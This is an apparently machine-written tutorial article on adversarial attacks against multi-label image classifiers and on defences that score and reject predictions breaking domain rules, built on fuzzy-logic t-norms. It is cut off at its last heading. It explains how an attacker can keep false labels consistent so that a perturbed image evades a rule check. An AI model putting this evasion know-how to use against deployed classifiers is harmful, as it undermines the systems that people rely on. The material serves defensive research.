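# Adversarial attacks that keep a classifier's predictions consistent with domain rules

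## Adversarial examples, image classifiers and labels that depend on each other

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An attacker might add a faint pattern to a photograph of a motorcycle so that the model labels it a cat, although people still see a motorcycle. Most research on such attacks concerns models that give each image exactly one label. Many practical systems give several, and the labels often depend on each other. For instance, every cat is an animal, and no vehicle is. An attack that adds the label "cat" without controlling the other labels may leave the image labeled as a vehicle and not as an animal, and a simple check on the output can reject that combination. An attacker who expects this check has a reason to make the false labels consistent, for example by having the attack also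 minimize a score for how badly a prediction breaks the rules.

### Classifiers and their outputs

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one number for each label in a fixed list. Today the function is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose coefficients (the weights) are learned from labelled examples. The raw number for a label is called its logit. A logit can be any real number, so a final step maps it to a number between 0 and 1.

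When exactly one label can be right, that last step is usually the softmax function. For l classes with logits z₁ to z_l, Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, write it as

f_k(x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_l)).

The outputs are all positive and add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The prediction is the class with the largest probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answer. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single-label classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

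### The standard single-label attack

An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels instead, in whatever direction makes the loss larger. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, give the general form of the problem, which amounts to

x⁎ = arg max over x′ of L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε.

Here x is the original image, y its true class, x′ a candidate for the altered image and L the loss. The perturbation bound ε limits the size of the change, as measured by the norm ‖·‖. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same L2 norm as a small change to many. The formula doesn't specify which wrong class the classifier should predict. A targeted attack does, by lowering the loss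 for a chosen wrong class rather than raising the loss for the true one.

Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples in neural networks, looked for the smallest perturbation that moves an image into a chosen class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Tondi and colleagues note that this minimisation is hard in general. Many later attacks instead set a limit on the perturbation's size in advance and maximise the loss within it.

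The workhorse for the bounded version is projected gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises a little. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, write out the targeted variant. Under the L∞ norm the procedure runs as follows:

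1. Add a small random perturbation to the original image, within the bound.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel value by a fixed step η: along the sign to raise the loss on the true class, or against it to lower the loss on a target.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. Wherever the total change exceeds ε, cut it back to ε, and return any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one.
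5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of iterations or until the prediction is the one the attacker wants.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, with a bound of 0.010, a step of 0.004 and no random start. If the gradient entry stays positive, the first two steps move the pixel to 0.504 and 0.508. The third would move it to 0.512, but the projection brings it back to 0.510. If the sign then flips, the next step moves it to 0.506. On the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, the bound is about two and a half brightness levels. With an L2 bound, the projection shrinks the entire perturbation by one common factor until its length is ε. The word "descent" fits even when the attacker raises the loss, because increasing a function is the same as decreasing its negative.

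An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It needs little computation, but it assumes that the gradient at the starting image still indicates how to increase the loss all the way to the edge of the allowed region. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also uses the search for a worst case within a bound for defence, as the inner half of a training procedure. The inner problem is to find the perturbed input with the highest loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

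Small perturbations also mislead newer systems that describe pictures in words. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) includes an attack that makes such a model mistake a military tank for an ambulance.

### What the attacker knows

Projected gradient descent needs gradients, and computing them exactly requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these weights and knows everything else about the model. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, use the term to mean access to the model, while Melacci and colleagues also include knowledge of any defence around it, so their attacker knows the rules behind a consistency check.

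A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Attackers commonly train a substitute model on similar data, run a gradient attack on it, and hope that the resulting image also fools the real model. They can also query the real model repeatedly, altering the image a little at a time and keeping the alterations that help. Some systems return a confidence score for each label, which shows the attacker whether a small alteration moved the prediction in the intended direction. Others return only the labels, which most small alterations leave unchanged.

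An adaptive attack is designed with a particular defence in mind. This category is independent of the other two, because an attacker can have every weight of a network without knowing that a rule check follows it, or can know the rules without having any weights. The rules are often common knowledge, like the fact that cats are animals. Knowledge of the rules matters a great deal when attacking a rule-based defence, and readers can't tell from the label "white-box" alone whether an experiment gave the attacker that knowledge.

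### Why several labels change the problem

Softmax outputs sum to 1, so lowering one class's logit raises the outputs of the other classes, and raising it lowers them. For example, logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car" give outputs of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an attacker lowers the "cat" logit to 0 and leaves the other two alone, the outputs become about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The predicted class is now "dog", although its logit has not changed, which makes the attacker's task easy. The prediction also always has the right form, because the classifier picks exactly one class and there is no other label for it to contradict.

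A multi-label classifier replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each label, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and usually counts a label as present when the result is at least 0.5, or equivalently when the logit z is at least 0. This formula does not tie one label to another, so the model can predict every label at once. As Melacci and colleagues point out, it can also assign no class to an input, which a softmax layer does not allow.

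Although the outputs are separate, a perturbation computed for one logit shifts the others by amounts that the attacker did not choose, because all the logits depend on the same pixels and, in most designs, on the same internal layers. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) describe how switching one label may change none, some or all of the others. An attack on one classifier can also affect another that shares only its input. In *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021), Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues attacked a classifier that predicts gender from face photographs, and the accuracy of a separate classifier that detects glasses fell from 98.69% to 88.42%.

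The attacker also has to decide what counts as success. A single-label classifier with 20 classes has 19 wrong answers for each image, while a multi-label classifier with 20 labels has 2²⁰ possible outputs, of which 1,048,575 are wrong. Melacci and colleagues observe that an attack could aim to switch off some or all of the labels that truly apply to an image, or to switch on one or more that do not. When the labels depend on each other, many of these outputs make no sense, and an attacker who picks labels carelessly will produce some of them.

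Mahmood and Elhamifar open their 2024 paper with a photograph of a person and a bicycle. The classifier reports "person" and "bicycle", and also the broader categories "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". Their attack aims only at "bicycle", and it succeeds in switching that label off. For perturbation bounds below 0.2, however, "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" stay on. Above 0.125 the prediction for "person" changes too, although nobody meant to touch it. The two ranges overlap, so no perturbation size in the example removes the bicycle together with its broader categories and leaves the person alone. (An earlier version of the figure, in Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, puts the first limit at 0.175, which leaves the overlap in place.)

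The attacked output breaks the rule that a vehicle must be one of the listed kinds, because "vehicle" is still on but "bicycle" is off and no other kind is predicted. It still satisfies the rule "every bicycle is a vehicle", since a vehicle need not be a bicycle. The first rule is reliable only if the list covers every kind of vehicle. A classifier with no label for rickshaws could correctly report a vehicle of no listed kind, and a check that enforces the rule would raise a false alarm.

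An obvious remedy is to penalise the attack for changing other labels. If Ω is the set of labels to change, the plain attack maximises the loss on Ω, while the cautious version maximises the loss on Ω minus the loss on all the remaining labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar tested both in 2024 and found two faults in the cautious version. First, keeping every other label fixed can itself force a contradiction, because an attack that removes "vehicle" and preserves "car" leaves a car that is not a vehicle. Second, the two parts of the objective tend to conflict. On OpenImages, a collection with 9,600 labels, the gradient that changes the target labels and the gradient that preserves the rest had a strongly negative correlation, so they partly cancelled at each step, and the success rate fell sharply as the target set grew from one label to five. Mahmood and Elhamifar hypothesise that the network has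 learned accidental correlations between labels, so that changing one of two correlated labels while holding the other requires changing the pixels in opposite directions.

In their results for a network named ML-GCN on the PASCAL VOC collection, both attacks, with one target label and a bound of 0.01, changed the target on practically every image. Surprisingly, the plain attack also left a coherent set of labels more often than the cautious one, on 75.5% of the images against 68.9%. On NUS-WIDE, a larger collection with more labels, the shares were 43.5% and 27.4%. Related labels often occur together in training photographs, so the plain attack changes them along with the target. It also flips more labels unrelated to the target (4.9% of them against 3.0% on PASCAL VOC). An attacker who ignores the rules therefore does not always break them, and a check on coherence would have missed a good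 share of these attacks, though the attacker cannot control which ones.

### Multi-label attacks that ignore the rules

*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) was the first general treatment of the subject. One of its motivating cases is a spammer who wants an image system to stop recognising a picture as spam but still label it as scenery. The paper therefore defines a targeted attack using two sets of labels. Every label in set A must change, every label in set B must keep its value, and all other labels may change or stay the same. The task is to find the smallest perturbation that meets these conditions.

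The most direct of their methods, ML-CW, turns each demand into a penalty that is positive while a label's score is on the wrong side of its threshold and zero otherwise. The attack then minimises the size of the perturbation plus λ times the sum of the penalties, using a binary search to find a suitable λ. They tested it on Inception v3, a network built for single-label recognition, after replacing its softmax layer with sigmoid outputs and retraining it on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 possible labels such as "person", "sheep" and "bicycle".

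The attack failed in 7% of cases when it had to remove the label "person" from 100 images while holding the other 19 labels fixed, and in 8% when it had to add "sheep" to 100 images without sheep. In a broader test on 1,000 images, it had to switch one random label on and another off, and it missed 5% of the intended changes. The fast gradient sign method missed 90%, which suggests that one straight step is a poor way to control 20 labels at once. In the hardest test, which required reversing all 20 labels of an image, ML-CW missed 55% of the changes on the 2007 edition of the data but only 5% on the 2012 edition. This gap is a reason not to read much into any one of these figures.

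Coherence did not come up in these experiments because the 20 labels in PASCAL VOC all name concrete kinds of thing, with no broader categories among them. Removing one label and keeping the other 19 therefore never leaves a parent label without a child. Mahmood and Elhamifar later added 15 abstract categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. With all 35 labels, removing one and keeping the rest could produce contradictions.

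Later work has mostly added new attack goals or reduced what the attacker needs to know. By 2024 the goals included hiding one label, hiding all labels, and flipping every label. Liu and colleagues added the goal of switching on as many labels as possible. They ran nine attack algorithms against two classifiers on four image collections. The iterative algorithms did far better than the one-step ones, and in some settings a few of them switched on every label in the collection. Such an output breaks any rule that two labels exclude each other, so it would be among the easiest attacks for a rule check to catch.

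Tondi and colleagues aimed to control many labels precisely at once. Their method approximates the network near the image by a linear function and finds the acceptable output it can reach with the smallest change to the pixels. That output need not be the one nearest to the current prediction, because moving in some directions in the output space takes much smaller pixel changes than moving in others. On PASCAL VOC, the attack could change up to 10 of the 20 labels in a chosen way. The authors acknowledge that some label combinations may be impossible in practice, but define their multi-label setting as one in which all combinations can occur. The attack therefore treats contradictory targets the same way as sensible ones.

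*Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the dependence between labels to keep the perturbation small. The attack measures which labels occur together and targets the label most correlated with the one under attack. These correlations are tendencies in a set of photographs, not rules. "Person" and "bicycle" often appear together, but a photograph of a bicycle without a person breaks no rule.

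An attacker who wants a reusable perturbation, one pattern that works on any image, would ordinarily need a separate pattern for each combination of labels. This quickly becomes impractical: Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, count more than 53,000 ways to choose five labels from 25. They instead learn one pattern per label, and these patterns still work when added together, so the attacker can assemble an attack on any chosen set of labels in constant time.

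Black-box attacks on multi-label models arrived later than white-box ones. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks*, adapted eight single-label methods, three that use confidence scores and five that see only labels. When the goal was to hide all labels, most of them succeeded more than 60% of the time against ML-GCN and more than 30% against a second network, ML-LIW. Results varied with the goal, which the researchers attributed to correlations between labels, and the methods did poorly when the goal was to reverse every label.

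*MLA-CoE* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the most restricted setting, in which the attacker sees only the predicted labels and wants to hide exactly one of them. Without access to gradients, the attacker uses an object detector to find the object, blurs it heavily until the label disappears, and then runs an evolutionary search to remove as much of the alteration as possible without bringing the label back. On 100 images from each of two editions of PASCAL VOC, with at most 10,000 queries per image, this hid the chosen label on 81% and 91% of images for ML-GCN and on 66% and 73% for ML-LIW. An attempt counted as a success only if the perturbation stayed within about 5% of the pixel range on average (an L2 norm under 38.8). The previous label-only method, from *Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels* (2025), reached between 30% and 51% in the same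 comparison.

This attack also requires every label except the hidden one to keep its value. That makes the attack harder to notice when the labels are a flat list of objects, but if the list includes "vehicle", it would reproduce the bicycle problem by design. Mahmood and Elhamifar's remedy is to use a graph of label relations to work out which other labels must change before the attack starts.

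### Rules about outputs, not inputs

The rules that such an output breaks are relations among labels. In the general pattern given by Melacci and colleagues, an input that belongs to two classes must also belong to a third. Their rules apply to every input but don't restrict which inputs can exist. Other rules in this field do restrict inputs. For example, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and a loan applicant can't have started work before being born. An attack must respect these limits to produce a possible image or applicant, but an altered photograph can meet all of them and still be classified as a cat and not as an animal.

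A prediction can satisfy the rules and still be wrong. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a motorcycle "cat" and "animal" but not "motorcycle" or "vehicle". All four of these decisions are wrong, but they are consistent with each other.

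## Turning domain rules into a score that can be differentiated

A yes-or-no check can reject a contradictory prediction, but it can't guide a gradient-based attack, because most small changes to an image don't change its result and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. The attack needs a number that falls slightly when a prediction becomes slightly less contradictory. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic, had already built such numbers for training. They add a penalty for broken rules to the loss, so that a network can also learn from unlabeled images. Melacci and colleagues use this kind of penalty as their rule score, both to train classifiers and to check a trained classifier's output on a single image.

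### Degrees of truth

The first step is to read each sigmoid output as a degree of truth. If the output for "cat" is 0.9, the statement "this image shows a cat" is true to degree 0.9. Fuzzy logic, which allows such intermediate values, has arithmetic versions of "not", "and" and "or". "Not A" becomes 1 − A. "And" becomes a t-norm (short for triangular norm), a function T that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a third. The order and grouping of the inputs must make no difference, the result must never fall when an input rises, and T(1, a) must equal a (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*). All t-norms agree with ordinary "and" when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they differ in between. The product, T(a, b) = a·b, is a simple, smooth choice.

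The other connectives follow from these two. "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)", which gives 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). "If A and B, then C" fails only when A and B hold and C does not, so its degree of falsehood is

A · B · (1 − C).

Melacci and colleagues use this number as the rule's penalty. It is 0 when the rule holds completely, and 1 when A and B are 1 and C is 0. Its derivatives are B(1 − C) with respect to A, A(1 − C) with respect to B, and −AB with respect to C. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the premises A and B and raises the conclusion C.

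### The rule score

The rule score adds up the penalties P₁ to P_ℓ of all ℓ rules, each multiplied by a positive number μ that expresses the importance of the rule:

ϕ = μ₁P₁ + μ₂P₂ + … + μ_ℓP_ℓ.

During training, Melacci and colleagues average this sum over many images. For a single test image, they use the sum itself, which lies between 0 and the total of the importance weights.

Their introductory example has four labels (cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle) and four rules. Suppose that a classifier gives a clean photograph of a motorbike the outputs 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 and 0.96, in that order. A careless attack that adds "cat" changes them to 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.90. A coherent attack changes them to 0.90, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.06. With every importance weight set to 1, the penalties are as follows:

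| Rule | Penalty | Clean motorbike | Careless "cat" | Coherent "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cat is an animal | cat × (1 − animal) | 0.019 | 0.810 | 0.072 |
| Every motorbike is a vehicle | motorbike × (1 − vehicle) | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| No vehicle is an animal | vehicle × animal | 0.029 | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| At least one label is on | (1 − cat)(1 − animal)(1 − motorbike)(1 − vehicle) | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
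| **Rule score ϕ** | sum | **0.09** | **0.91** | **0.18** |

The careless attack scores ten times as high as the clean photograph, almost entirely because of the first rule. The coherent attack scores only twice as high as the clean photograph, and a rejection threshold between 0.18 and 0.91 would let it through.

If all outputs are exactly 0 or 1, ϕ with equal weights counts the broken rules. For outputs in between, ϕ is an expected count, provided each rule mentions a label only once, as these four do. If every label were switched on or off at random and independently, with the classifier's output as the chance of "on", each rule's penalty would be the probability of breaking that rule, and ϕ would be the expected number of broken rules. Uncertain outputs therefore raise the score, as contradictory ones do. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for all four labels scores 0.81, not far below the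 careless attack. The coherent attack scores higher than the clean photograph because its outputs are a little further from 0 and 1.

Real classifiers don't reach zero on ordinary images either, even when training with the rules lowers their scores. For one type of network, Melacci and colleagues report that this training cut the average score on test images from 0.58 to 0.21 on ANIMALS, a collection of photographs of seven species with labels for their attributes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow classes and 20 broader ones, the average fell from 1.44 to 1.04. Scores from different collections are not comparable because each has its own list of rules.

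The importance weights are a matter of judgement. Melacci and colleagues suggest weighting each rule by its certainty, if known, and otherwise setting all the weights to 1. The weights for training can differ from those for testing, because some rules may need more or less weight during training to keep gradient descent out of poor solutions.

### Two encodings of mutual exclusion

The rule that no vehicle is an animal excludes one pair of labels. In ANIMALS and CIFAR-100, every photograph shows exactly one of the main classes, so the rules must exclude all pairs of main classes and also require at least one main class to be present. Melacci and colleagues expressed this requirement in two ways.

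The first is a single long formula: either class 1 is on and all the others are off, or class 2 is on and all the others are off, and so on. With outputs p₁ to p_n and the product t-norm, its penalty is

∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ · ∏_{j≠i} (1 − pⱼ)).

The second splits the requirement into n + 1 rules. One states that at least one class is on. The others state, for each class i, that if class i is on then all the others are off, with the penalty

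pᵢ · (1 − ∏_{j≠i} (1 − pⱼ)).

The two encodings accept the same predictions when every output is exactly 0 or 1. Melacci and colleagues used the first for the seven species in ANIMALS. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, they had trouble balancing the first encoding against the loss on labelled images and found the second easier to tune. They attribute this to the second encoding's many soft constraints, some of which the optimiser can violate while satisfying the rest.

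The second encoding also has larger gradients. Suppose every output is 0.5, as it might be early in training. With seven classes, the derivative of the first penalty with respect to any one output is about 0.07, which is small but usable. With 100 classes, each case in the formula is a product of 100 factors of 0.5, and the derivative shrinks to about 10⁻²⁸. In the second encoding, the rule "if class i is on then all the others are off" has a derivative close to 1 with respect to pᵢ, however many classes there are.

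Rules with many alternatives in the conclusion have a different defect. In CIFAR-100, "fish" implies "aquarium fish", "flatfish", "ray", "shark" or "trout". If the classifier gives "fish" a score of 1 and each of the five a score of 0.3, the penalty is only 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, even though the classifier predicts none of the five. Melacci and colleagues point out more generally that a conclusion joined by "or" is easier to satisfy than one joined by "and", so rules with "and" are likely to be more useful for catching bad predictions.

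### Product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz

The product is one of three classic t-norms. The Gödel t-norm takes the smaller of the two inputs, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm takes a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Their values are often close, but their gradients are very different. The table applies them to the rule that every cat is an animal, writing c for the output for "cat" and a for "animal":

| | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
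|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | c(1 − a) | min(c, 1 − a) | max(0, c − a) |
| Penalty at c = 0.90, a = 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Derivatives for c and a | 0.80 and −0.90 | 0 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Penalty at c = 0.60, a = 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Derivatives for c and a | 0.30 and −0.60 | 0 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

The Gödel penalty changes only one label at a time, a property that van Krieken and colleagues call single-passing. Its gradients are strong, but a tiny change in an output can move the whole gradient from one label to another. The Łukasiewicz penalty changes both labels equally or not at all. With two inputs, it has no gradient on half of all possible values. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that with n inputs, only a fraction 1/n! of the possible values gives any gradient.

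Under one of the rules for ANIMALS, an ungulate with long legs, a long neck, a tawny coat and dark spots is a giraffe. Suppose the classifier scores each of the five premises at 0.7 and "giraffe" at 0. It has clearly broken the rule, yet the Łukasiewicz penalty and its gradient are both 0. With six labels, only 1/720 of the possible combinations of scores give a gradient. The product penalty is 0.17, so an optimiser can make progress, though more slowly than on a short rule. *sLTN* (2026) lists this weakness of the product as a case of vanishing gradients, alongside single-passing gradients and gradients that explode near 0 or 1. According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), taking the logarithm of the product partly solves the problem.

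Van Krieken and colleagues also compared the t-norms by training networks to classify handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images. The rest of the training signal came from rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". Without the rules, the network classified 95.2% of the test digits correctly. The product raised this to 96.5%, while Gödel reached 95.3% and Łukasiewicz 94.9%. Only the product gave a clear gain, but its rules had ten times the weight in the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the t-norm.

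The product version in that experiment sums the logarithms of the rules' truth values, whereas Melacci and colleagues sum the plain penalties. The logarithm gives badly broken rules far more weight during optimization. At a truth value of 0.1, its slope is 10, compared with 1 for the plain penalty. However, *logLTN* (2023) points out that the mixture of ordinary and logarithmic values can't express some formulas, such as "everything is P or everything is Q".

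Product logic has become the usual choice for rules in a loss function. Networks that build the rules into their architecture more often use Gödel logic because they need a closed-form formula for the correction. According to *T-ILR* (2025), such a formula is known for product logic only in special cases.

### Satisfying a rule by switching off its premise

An "if" rule holds whenever its premise is false (vacuous truth), so an optimiser can satisfy the rule by making its premise false. At the careless prediction above, the derivative of ϕ is 0.81 for "cat", −0.01 for "animal", 0.09 for "motorbike" and −0.04 for "vehicle". The value for "animal" is close to zero because the cat rule favours a higher output for "animal" and the vehicle rule favours a lower one, each with a strength of 0.90. The fastest way to lower the score is therefore to switch "cat" off again, which restores coherence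 by undoing the attack. An attacker who uses ϕ needs another term in the objective to keep "cat" on. Doubling the importance of the cat rule would create a strong push to raise "animal" (a derivative of −0.91), but it would also increase the push against "cat" from 0.81 to 1.71.

Melacci and colleagues warn that an attacker might avoid rejection by switching off all the premises, so they recommend larger weights for rules that favour switching labels on. If all four outputs in the example are 0, the first three rules hold and only the fourth is broken.

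Weighting the rules can't make up for a missing one. Sixteen of the eighteen rules for ANIMALS are implications, and most of those that mention a species have it in the conclusion. For example, a bird that doesn't fly and has long legs, a long neck and black colouring is an ostrich. There is no rule that an ostrich is a bird, so a prediction of only "ostrich" and "white" satisfies all eighteen rules. The rules for CIFAR-100 rule out more predictions like this because they run in both directions. Every trout is a fish, and every fish is one of the five listed kinds.

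The shortcut also distorts training, a problem that He, Dai and Li (2022) call implication bias in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. They made a small data set of coloured shapes in which every blue shape was a circle and every circle was blue. They then trained a network on the shape labels plus one rule, either "blue implies circle" or "circle implies blue", using the same product-based implication as Melacci and colleagues. The network predicted the colours correctly before this training but stopped predicting blue afterwards. Most of the samples were neither blue nor circular, so they already satisfied the rule. But when the premise and conclusion are both near 0, the derivative with respect to the premise is close to 1, so each of these samples still lowered the network's score for the premise slightly.

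Their remedy is to give less weight to samples with a low loss, for example by squaring the loss. When the premise and conclusion are both at 0.05, squaring the plain penalty reduces its derivative with respect to the premise from 0.95 to 0.09. With the premise at 0.90 and the conclusion at 0.10, the derivative rises from 0.90 to 1.46. Van Krieken and colleagues get a similar effect by passing the truth value of the implication through a sigmoid, which flattens the gradient where the rule already holds. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) replaces the fuzzy translation with a loss on probability distributions, but its method still depends on the quality of the handwritten rules.

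Lowering the premise's truth value is sometimes correct. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels an object as a raven but not black. Most things in the world are neither ravens nor black, so the "raven" label is more likely to be wrong. In their digit experiment with the product, 92% of the total gradient went to the premises, and 99% of that was in the right direction. The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the premises were false to begin with, and the researchers count only results above 99% as confidently better than chance.

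A rule set can also have a symmetry that no weighting removes. In the four-label example, exchanging "cat" with "motorbike" and "animal" with "vehicle" leaves the set of rules unchanged. Swapping the clean motorbike's outputs in the same way, to 0.95, 0.96, 0.02 and 0.03, makes all four labels wrong but leaves the score unchanged. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study this kind of error in training. In their simplest case, a network has to match four outputs to the digits 0 to 3, given only that the first and last add up to 3 and so do the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy both conditions, but only one is right. They prove that deciding whether a set of rules allows only the intended assignment is coNP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

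### Newer logics for training

T-norm penalties are still used for related labels. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification*, Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2026) combine a t-norm penalty with a method for representing uncertainty. They report that consistency between narrow and broad labels was 0.974 to 0.979 on CIFAR-100 and above 0.990 on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, with little or no loss of accuracy.

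A formula can also be scored with probability instead of fuzzy logic, and *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that can do either. The probabilistic score is the sum of the probabilities of all label combinations that satisfy the rules. In the four-label example, 4 of the 16 combinations satisfy them: "animal" alone, "cat" with "animal", "vehicle" alone, and "motorbike" with "vehicle". If the labels are independent, the probability that they satisfy the rules is 0.91 for the clean motorbike, 0.09 for the careless attack and 0.82 for the coherent attack. The fuzzy score leads to nearly the same judgement here. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many labels, and He and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for most real tasks.

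Other systems come from machine learning rather than logic. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes one called DL2, in which 0 means true, "and" adds penalties and "or" multiplies them. The rule score of Melacci and colleagues resembles a hybrid, since it uses the product t-norm within each rule and addition across rules. The fuzzy logics have a longer history and are the only systems in the 2026 paper's comparison with an established theory of proofs.

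Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, try to combine the strengths of both traditions. They start from a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas about a property called shadow-lifting: raising either input always raises the result, so neither input can hide the other's gradient. No operation on real numbers can have this property, be associative and also treat "A and A" as equal to "A". The Gödel minimum lacks the first property. The product lacks the last, since an A of 0.5 gives 0.25 for "A and A". The new logic, QLL, gives up the last property too, but works with unbounded numbers similar to logits, where 0 or less means that a rule holds. Its "and" is a smoothed maximum,

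(1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

which approaches the ordinary maximum as p grows. With p = 1 and two rules at 2 (broken) and −1 (satisfied), the broken one gets 95% of the gradient and the other still gets 5%.

In one test, the classifier had to recognise the visible faces of a die and never report two opposite faces together. For networks trained with product logic, a gradient-based search found no rule-breaking image near 92.2% of the test images. A formal verifier, which covers every image within the same distance, proved the rule for only 3.4% and left 10.3% undecided, so the search had missed most of the violations. For networks trained with QLL, the search found no violation near 51.5% of the test images, and the verifier proved the rule for 14.7%. For a network trained without any rules, the verifier proved it for 6.2%. Flinkow and colleagues attribute such gaps to fuzzy-logic gradients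 that vanish once a rule holds, which leaves the search with no direction to move in.

These results don't transfer directly to the rule score. The product logic in this comparison uses a different implication and negation, the verified share for QLL varied by about 10 points between runs, and the researchers call their experiments purely demonstrative. Vanishing gradients at satisfied rules also seriously hinder a search for violations, but are much less of a problem for an attacker who starts from a contradiction and wants to remove it.

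## Rejecting predictions that break the rules

The rule score can serve as a defence both in training, where it makes predictions on ordinary images more coherent, and at test time, where it lets the system reject inputs whose predictions are incoherent. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues proposed this combination in *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (2020) and extended it to single-label classifiers in their 2022 paper.

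### Training with the rule score

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise

ordinary loss + λ · ϕ.

The ordinary loss compares the outputs with the known labels, ϕ is the average rule score over the training images, and λ sets the weight given to coherence. Since ϕ depends only on the outputs, it also applies to images without labels. For ANIMALS, Melacci and colleagues kept labels on 30% of the 5,808 training images and hid 90% of the labels on those, leaving about three of 33 known per image. The rules fill some of the gaps. For example, if an image has the label "hair", the network should also predict "mammal". If every image had complete labels, the rules would add no information during training, but the system could still use them to check predictions afterwards.

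Cross-validation, which compares candidate settings on data held out from training, selected a λ of 0.01 for ANIMALS, 3 for CIFAR-100, and 0.1 for PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs labeled with 20 kinds of object and 44 kinds of part. A larger λ makes predictions more consistent with the rules but can make them less accurate. On CIFAR-100, raising λ from 3 to 10 reduced one network's average rule score on test images from 1.04 to 0.73, but also reduced its accuracy on the 100 narrow classes from 55.6% to 52.8%.

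Training doesn't strictly enforce the rules, because some violations can be traded for a lower ordinary loss. It also applies the penalty only at the training images, so nothing guarantees that predictions on other images will follow the rules. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) makes the same point about penalty terms in general. *Position* (2026) describes a similar pattern in neural networks that solve constraint problems. They are nearly perfect on familiar problems but break constraints when the difficulty changes, and extra computation reduces these violations without eliminating them. Such violations are a defect in a constraint solver, but a rejection check depends on them because it works only if ϕ rises as an input moves away from ordinary images.

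### The rejection threshold

The system refuses to classify an input x whenever

ϕ(x) > τ.

Melacci and colleagues set the threshold τ by scoring a validation set of clean images and allowing the check to reject about 10% of them. For ANIMALS, about 124 of the 1,244 validation images score above τ. These images come from the same distribution as the training images, but training did not enforce the rules on them, so their scores are a better guide to new clean images than the training scores, which would probably give too low a threshold.

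The check needs no examples of attacks and, if the classifier already predicts all the labels, no extra training. The network still runs only once per image, and the time needed to compute the penalties grows almost linearly with the number of rules. Many other detectors compare each input with stored training examples. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, 2023), a thesis by one of Melacci's co-authors, describes a detector that stores more than 5,000 training examples for a dataset with ten classes.

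How much an attacker gains by keeping predictions consistent with the rules depends on what happens after the classifier refuses an input. Melacci and colleagues count a refused adversarial example as correctly handled, which makes sense if a person then looks at the image. But if a spam filter lets through every message it refuses to classify, a spammer has no reason to avoid refusal.

### Where careless attacks land

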